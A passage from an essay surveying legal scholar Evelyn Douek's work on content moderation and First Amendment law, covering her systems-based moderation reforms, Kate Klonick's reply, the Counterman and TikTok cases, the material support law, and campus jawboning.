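Platforms would also have to keep data about how they make decisions and reveal where their errors cluster. They would report whether labels and demotion work, and how design changes, such as making reporting tools easier to find, affect what users do. Each year they would publish a plan explaining the purpose of their rules, how they enforce them and how they guard against failure. Douek expects the planning itself to help, because it makes staff think about risks in advance. It also leaves a record that regulators can check later, other companies can learn from and the public can comment on.

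Appeals would remain, but as what she calls aggregated claims. A reviewer would examine all the adverse decisions under one rule over a set period and look for patterns. For the mask ban, the reviewer would study every advertisement Facebook had blocked in a given month, and would probably notice the volunteers' problem. Platforms would also need a quality assurance system. Douek admits that quality is hard to define for speech decisions, but says that the only thing worse than trying to define it "is not trying".

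Users could complain to an external regulator, which could investigate platforms and penalise those that failed to make the required disclosures. Douek answers the possible objection that this is slow and weak by citing the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It made companies publish privacy policies and honour them, and this produced evidence and political support for stronger regulation.

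Doctorow found the paper exciting but thought the critique "a lot crisper than the recommendations", which seems fair. Waldman worried that compliance work can become a performance. A company could publish an impressive plan every year and change nothing, which would be another form of accountability theater. The proposals depend heavily on someone checking the companies' figures, as Douek's 2021 article had recommended.

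### Klonick's reply

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, had written one of the works behind the standard picture, "The New Governors" (2018). She replied in 2023 with *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, published in the *Harvard Law Review*'s online forum. She agrees that moderation is a complex system, but objects that scholars had been describing it as one for two decades and that the standard picture "simply does not exist".

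She shows that Douek based the picture on eight works listed in a footnote, without explaining why she chose them over many others. Douek quotes several of the eight out of context. She cites Rebecca MacKinnon's 2012 book *Consent of the Networked* for the remark that Facebook's policy staff play lawmaker, judge, jury and police. *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* quotes the surrounding sentences, in which MacKinnon describes a system combining automated detection with human review. Douek also quotes the legal scholar Kyle Langvardt's description of lawyers' instinct to demand a hearing, but in the same passage he warned that individual challenges would not "translate to anything systemic".

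Klonick was defending her own work, but she has the stronger argument on this point, and Douek's own 2021 article supports her. In it, Douek relied on Mike Ananny, a communication scholar who had already called moderation probabilistic, and quoted Tarleton Gillespie, another of the eight, calling it "as much a problem of logistics as a problem of values". Douek's complaint is still partly right, because not all the earlier scholars who described the system gave its automated parts the weight they later deserved. She had observed that "The New Governors", a 73-page article, discusses automated moderation only briefly, citing about three pages, and she attributed this to how fast the technology had spread.

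Klonick and Douek also disagree about why lawmakers concentrate on individual rights. Klonick reads Douek as blaming academics and says the fault lies with the media or with lawmakers themselves. Douek is more cautious in her abstract, where she writes that the court-like picture underlies most regulatory and academic discussion and leads both regulators and scholars astray. Her 2021 article contains a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on misleading scholarship, which is that each moderation decision looks like a traditional speech case and people have strong intuitions about due process. Whether the reforms are good ideas doesn't depend on who misled whom.

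Klonick's more practical worry is that Douek presents an either-or choice between an old "first wave" of thinking and a new second one. Advocates had fought hard to win users explanations and appeals, and a theory that dismisses these as theatre could help companies take them away. Individual decisions are also part of the system, so anyone who thinks in systems should care about them too. Klonick quotes a line of Douek's that partly answers this worry, saying that the tools of reform must be "expanded beyond individual error correction", which implies keeping the old tools and adding new ones.

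Douek's emphasis had still shifted. In 2021 she wanted "robust procedural protections" for people who lose their accounts, and suggested that users might forgive mistakes more readily if platforms had a reliable way to correct them. Her earlier position seems sounder, because someone who has lost an account needs it back whatever the company's overall error rate, and individual appeals can supply some of the evidence that a systemic review would use.

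Klonick also doubts that the programme is as modest as it looks. She says that many of the reforms were already in the literature, and that the new element is a government agency overseeing the least visible parts of moderation, with the aim of setting more specific standards later. Douek's measures mostly concern process and disclosure, which limits the danger. But an agency that can demand explanations of how a platform treats speech can also pressure the platform, and Douek needs to explain what would prevent that.

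### Stanford

Stanford Law School hired Douek in July 2022, two months after she completed her doctorate and five months before the final version of the Harvard article appeared. She continued to address a wider audience, hosting the first season of *Views on First*, the Knight Institute's podcast about the First Amendment.

Douek's research depends partly on what companies choose to tell outsiders. She talks to platforms but takes no money for it and signs no nondisclosure agreements. Companies may tell her less as a result, but she is free to write about what she hears.

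## Teaching and First Amendment scholarship at Stanford, 2022 to 2026

Douek's first course at Stanford, in spring 2023, was "Platform Regulation and the First Amendment". According to Stanford University's list of her courses, she taught it again the next spring but not in the following two years. By 2024–25 she was teaching constitutional law, a separate course on free speech, and a first-year discussion group called "What Makes a Great Judicial Opinion?" Her research shifted similarly, from early articles in which she mostly asked how a company should justify limits on speech to recent ones in which she more often asks this of the US government.

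In 2024 she twice led a practicum, a course in which students work on a current policy problem. Its subject was university rules against doxxing, which means publishing someone's personal details, such as a home address, usually so that others can harass them. These rules are hard to write because the details are often true. According to her CV on Stanford Law School's website, in 2024–25 she was also an observer on a committee studying doxxing for the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states. The law school gave her its John Bingham Hurlbut Award for Excellence in Teaching in 2024 and promoted her from assistant to associate professor in 2025.

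From 2022 to 2024 Douek also hosted *Moderated Content*, a Stanford podcast, with Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Her Berkman Klein Center biography calls it "podcast content about content moderation that she moderates". Some episodes were close to live legal commentary. On the day in July 2024 when the Supreme Court ruled on two state laws about platforms, Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, came on Moderated Content for the second time in a week to explain the opinion. Lakier asked whether the Court had issued any others that day. (It had also granted Donald Trump broad immunity from prosecution.)

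### Work with Genevieve Lakier

Lakier has been Douek's most frequent co-author since 2022, when they began reexamining well-known First Amendment cases in a series of posts for the Knight Institute. In 2023, they and Eugene Volokh, another free speech scholar, filed a Supreme Court brief supporting the state against a speaker.

In *Counterman v. Colorado*, Billy Counterman had been convicted of stalking after sending hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. The Supreme Court treated his case as one about threats and asked what prosecutors must prove about a speaker's state of mind. Douek and Lakier thought this misdescribed the case, because the harm of stalking comes largely from repeated, unwanted contact. A week after the oral argument, they published "The Supreme Court Seems Poised to Decide an Imaginary Case" in *The Atlantic*.

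The Court ruled for Counterman that June, holding that prosecutors must show he at least recklessly disregarded the risk that his messages would come across as threats. The majority feared that a lower standard would deter lawful speech. That concern is serious if the offence is making threats but weaker if it is repeatedly contacting someone. Justice Sonia Sotomayor cited the scholars' brief in a separate opinion agreeing with the result. Douek and Lakier returned to the problem in a 2025 article for the *California Law Review*.

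They also wrote "Lochner.com?", which the *Harvard Law Review* published in 2024. The title refers to *Lochner v New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. American lawyers use the case as shorthand for judges overriding elected legislatures on economic policy. In *The First Amendment's Real Lochner Problem*, Lakier had described the common complaint that free speech law repeats this mistake by protecting advertising and other commercial speech. The 2024 title raises the question of whether the same complaint applies to internet companies.

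The question had become pressing because of *Moody v. NetChoice*, the ruling Lakier had discussed on the podcast. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting what platforms could take down. The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but said that the First Amendment largely protects a platform's choices about which posts to carry. Volokh replied to Douek and Lakier in *Free Speech and Private Power* (2025), which he serialised on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. He agreed with much of their article, but while they criticised the Court's recent cases, he mostly asked what those cases would allow in future. He reads *Moody* as protecting a company that presents "a curated compilation of speech" but not as giving owners a categorical right to control their property. If he is right, legislatures have more room to regulate platforms than a comparison with *Lochner* suggests.

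### Medical misinformation

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, platforms that had long refused to judge what was true began removing false claims about the virus. In *The Politics and Perverse Effects of the Fight Against Online Medical Misinformation*, Douek (2025) asked why this policy went from widespread praise to political disaster within a few years, and which health claims platforms should remove.

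The companies had justified removing false claims about the virus by saying that the claims could lead directly to physical harm and that health authorities could identify them. Mark Zuckerberg put such claims "in a different class" from other misinformation. Both justifications soon weakened. The authorities changed their advice, most famously on masks. Trump promoted useless cures, so a platform that removed such claims seemed to be taking sides in an election year.

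Politicians kept demanding more, and platforms extended their rules to claims with a much looser connection to physical harm. Some removed posts blaming 5G phone networks for spreading the virus, and for four months Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made. Douek sees an important difference between someone who burns down a phone mast because of a conspiracy theory, knowing that he is destroying property, and someone who swallows a fake cure without knowing that she is hurting herself. In her view, the person who takes the fake cure has a better claim to protection from whoever recommended it.

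American courts draw a similar line. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, because a government that could punish speech just for being false could punish its critics. Doctors are a partial exception, since patients can sue them over bad advice given in the consulting room, but they may give the same advice to millions on television. The legal scholar Claudia Haupt calls this the "Dr. Oz paradox", after the television doctor Mehmet Oz. Douek thinks the distinction makes sense, because patients depend on their doctors' knowledge and courts judge doctors by the profession's standards. Platforms have no comparable expertise and no such relationship with their users.

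Her best example of the danger is a 2021 bill by Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, to reduce platforms' legal protection for "health misinformation", a term the Secretary of Health and Human Services would have helped define. By the time Douek's essay appeared, Trump had chosen Robert F. Kennedy Jr. for that job. Klobuchar had complained that platforms were too slow to act against a group of prominent spreaders of vaccine falsehoods that included Kennedy.

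Douek concludes that platforms might justifiably remove a post that urges people to take a harmful or useless cure, but should leave up theories about where the virus came from. She also concludes that they should have stricter rules for advertisements. She repeats her 2022 proposal to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who deal with officials, and asks companies to let researchers study what their pandemic measures achieved. The Oversight Board had asked Meta to publish a review of what its measures achieved, and Meta declined.

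In 2019 Douek found little in American free speech doctrine worth importing into Australia. Here she draws lessons from it, though she still thinks platforms should not adopt First Amendment standards as their own rules.

The case for stronger moderation is based on the number of deaths from misinformation. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar whom Douek cites, reported that misinformation may have led as many as 12 million Americans to go without a COVID-19 vaccine, resulting in an estimated 300 deaths a day. Douek accepts that misinformation kills people but doesn't say clearly how her test would treat false claims about vaccine safety, which matter most to this argument.

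She also argues that removing a lot of content causes distrust. This is plausible, but she relies mainly on the judgement of other commentators. She notes that a similar feared effect, in which corrections make people believe a falsehood more firmly, turned out to be rare. Outsiders would need the companies' data to settle the question, so her request for access is well founded even if she turns out to be wrong about distrust.

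### Terrorism law and cautious platforms

Platforms' private contacts with health officials led to *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit accusing the Biden administration of jawboning, or pressuring private bodies to suppress speech that the government could not lawfully ban itself. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the kind of traceable injury that entitles someone to sue. In *The Long Online Shadow of the Material Support Law*, Douek (2025) examined a subject on which officials may not need to apply pressure because a vague criminal law already creates it.

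The law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a group that the US government has designated a foreign terrorist organisation, even if the giver does not intend to help with violence. Support includes services and expert advice as well as money, and the penalty can be twenty years in prison. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), human rights groups wanted to teach two designated organisations, one Kurdish and one Tamil, to pursue their aims peacefully, for example by petitioning the United Nations. The Court held that Congress could forbid even this, because help with lawful work strengthens the organisation as a whole. It deferred to the government on national security. It also said that Americans remained free to praise such groups independently, and that it was not approving a similar ban on helping domestic organisations.

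Douek argues that a law about foreign groups cannot leave American debate untouched in this way. No court has decided whether a platform provides a forbidden service when it lets a designated group keep an account. As with Australia's law on violent material, the threat of prosecution encourages companies to remove anything doubtful. After an attack, some companies deliberately accept less accurate results from their moderation software to keep up with the volume of posts.

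Her clearest evidence comes from Zoom, the video-call company, which in 2020 cancelled university events with Leila Khaled, a Palestinian militant associated with a designated group. Zoom's representatives later said they were unsure whether hosting her would count as providing a service, and had not wanted to take the risk. Even Truth Social, Trump's platform, tells users that the law requires it to exclude content from terrorist organisations.

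Platforms' mistakes also affect many people outside such groups. A YouTube tool for finding terrorist propaganda deleted hundreds of thousands of videos documenting abuses in Syria and elsewhere. In 2021 Facebook removed posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem because its systems confused the name with that of a designated organisation. An independent review commissioned by Meta found unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, and attributed it partly to the company's interpretation of the material support law. These removals also limit what Americans see when they argue about Gaza.

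Douek compares platforms to the bookseller in *Smith v. California* (1959). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents, because booksellers who feared punishment would remove lawful books too. She concludes that the material support law is unconstitutional as applied to platforms, at least until Congress clarifies it.

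Douek's evidence shows that the law is one cause of the over-removal, but not how much of it the law causes. She admits that the companies have several motives. Users and advertisers dislike terrorist content, and European governments have also pressed platforms to remove it. Facebook and YouTube blocked a livestream with Khaled as well, but cited their own rules.

Cass Sunstein, one of Douek's doctoral supervisors, and Eric Posner draw the opposite lesson from terrorism online. They argue that the digital age calls for reconsidering First Amendment protection for terrorist speech. Without settling that dispute, Congress could address much of Douek's objection by stating that an ordinary social media account is not material support.

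### The TikTok ruling

In April 2024, Congress cited national security in passing a law that barred American companies from distributing the video app TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. An appeals court upheld the law in December 2024, and Douek criticised the decision in *The Atlantic* within a week. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent on 17 January 2025.

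In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the danger that China could collect Americans' personal data and avoided several harder questions. Reason's *All The Things TikTok v. Garland Did Not Decide* points out that the justices assumed "without deciding" that the law raised a First Amendment issue at all. Sotomayor wrote separately that it undoubtedly did. The Court also called the law "facially content neutral", meaning that its text did not single out any message, and so applied a more lenient standard than strict scrutiny. The justices thought Congress would have passed the law to protect data even if it had not also worried that China might secretly manipulate what users saw.

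In December 2025, Douek and Jameel Jaffer, the Knight Institute's executive director, attacked this reasoning in a Guardian article, *The US Supreme Court's TikTok Ruling is a Scandal*. They say that many legislators openly wanted to suppress particular content, especially videos of Israeli airstrikes in Gaza. A House committee report on the bill referred to "misinformation, disinformation, and propaganda". Courts usually strike down laws that affect speech when legislators had motives like these, but the Supreme Court upheld this one on another ground. The Court's members included Elena Kagan, whose work on improper motives Douek had cited in 2019.

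Experts had also told the justices that a ban would do little to stop China from collecting data, and that Congress could protect privacy while restricting speech less. The Knight First Amendment Institute made the latter argument in its own brief. Australian courts would have considered it at the second step of their proportionality test. Douek and Jaffer complain that the Court barely examined the question because it thought judges should not second-guess the executive on national security.

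Trump then suspended enforcement for 75 days and extended the suspension four times, without any legal basis, according to Douek and Jaffer. They infer that the threat was never urgent. They also argue that the ruling has given presidents an unusually powerful tool for jawboning, since a president can now threaten a platform with closure just by saying he will enforce an existing law.

The point about jawboning is persuasive, but the inference about urgency is weaker. A president may ignore a real danger, so Trump's refusal to act shows little about the evidence Congress had. The paper acknowledges that the Court could not have predicted his refusal. Its complaint about how little the justices tested the government's claims doesn't depend on anything Trump did later.

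The ruling also had defenders on the left. Writing in *The Nation*, Teachout (2025) welcomed it in *On TikTok, the Supreme Court Did the Right Thing* and described ByteDance as controlled by the Chinese government. Judge Sri Srinivasan of the appeals court had placed the law in a long line of American restrictions on "foreign control of mass communications channels". That history is a good reply to Douek and Jaffer's remark that banning foreign media is a habit of repressive states, but it is less helpful on the question of motive.

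Douek's CV lists a longer treatment, "TikTok v. Garland and the First Amendment Anti-Canon", as forthcoming in the *Supreme Court Review* in 2026. Lawyers use "anti-canon" for decisions taught as examples of what courts should not do.

### Universities and non-citizens

Universities face similar pressure through their budgets. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. In "Title VI as a Jawbone" (September 2024), Douek and Lakier argued that the statute's new importance in regulating campus protest raises significant First Amendment questions, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary. A university that fears losing its grants has a reason to restrict protests that the government could not ban. But universities must also protect students from discriminatory harassment, some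 of which consists of speech, so even officials who enforce Title VI in good faith will put some pressure on what people say.

Douek's "Federal Funding as a Jawbone" followed in June 2025, during the Trump administration's dispute with Harvard. She argued that the government's attempts to suppress speech at universities like Harvard violated the constitutional rule against jawboning. Harvard's case was clearer than *Murthy* because the administration had sent Harvard its demands in writing. The *Murthy* plaintiffs had struggled to show that officials, rather than the platforms' own judgement, had caused the removals.

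By then Douek had a personal reason to write about government pressure. In April 2025 she published *Can I Teach the First Amendment If I Only Have a Green Card?* in *The Atlantic*. A green card grants permanent residence but not citizenship. She was preparing to teach free speech again while the administration tried to deport immigrants, including green card holders, apparently just for their political views. She wrote that recent events suggested she should be careful about what she said, "perhaps even about free speech". That June, on the law school's podcast, she and her colleague Pamela Karlan discussed the essay and what such cases might mean for the future of American universities (described in Stanford Law School's *The Chilling Effect*, 2025).

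Later that year, Judge William Young ruled in *AAUP v. Rubio* that the deportation policy violated the First Amendment rights of the students it targeted and of the people who wanted to talk with them. Douek wrote about the decision in "AAUP v. Rubio and the Big Chill" on the legal blog Balkinization. The ruling may not undo the policy's chilling effect on speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Free Expression and the Rights of Non-Citizens* reports that immigrants were still weighing what they wanted to say against the security of their status. Platforms make a similar calculation under the material support law, though they do not risk deportation.

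### Artificial intelligence

Douek discussed faked media before chatbots became popular. In January 2020 she interviewed the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron for Lawfare about deepfakes, realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI. That May she appeared in a Berkman Klein Center video about doctored media and whether companies are responsible for false content beyond its effect on their own sites. In her 2025 essay on material support, she wrote that automated moderation tools "are improving but remain deeply imperfect" and can mistake news reports about terrorism for praise of it. Her CV, which includes work up to December 2025, lists no article with generative AI in its title.
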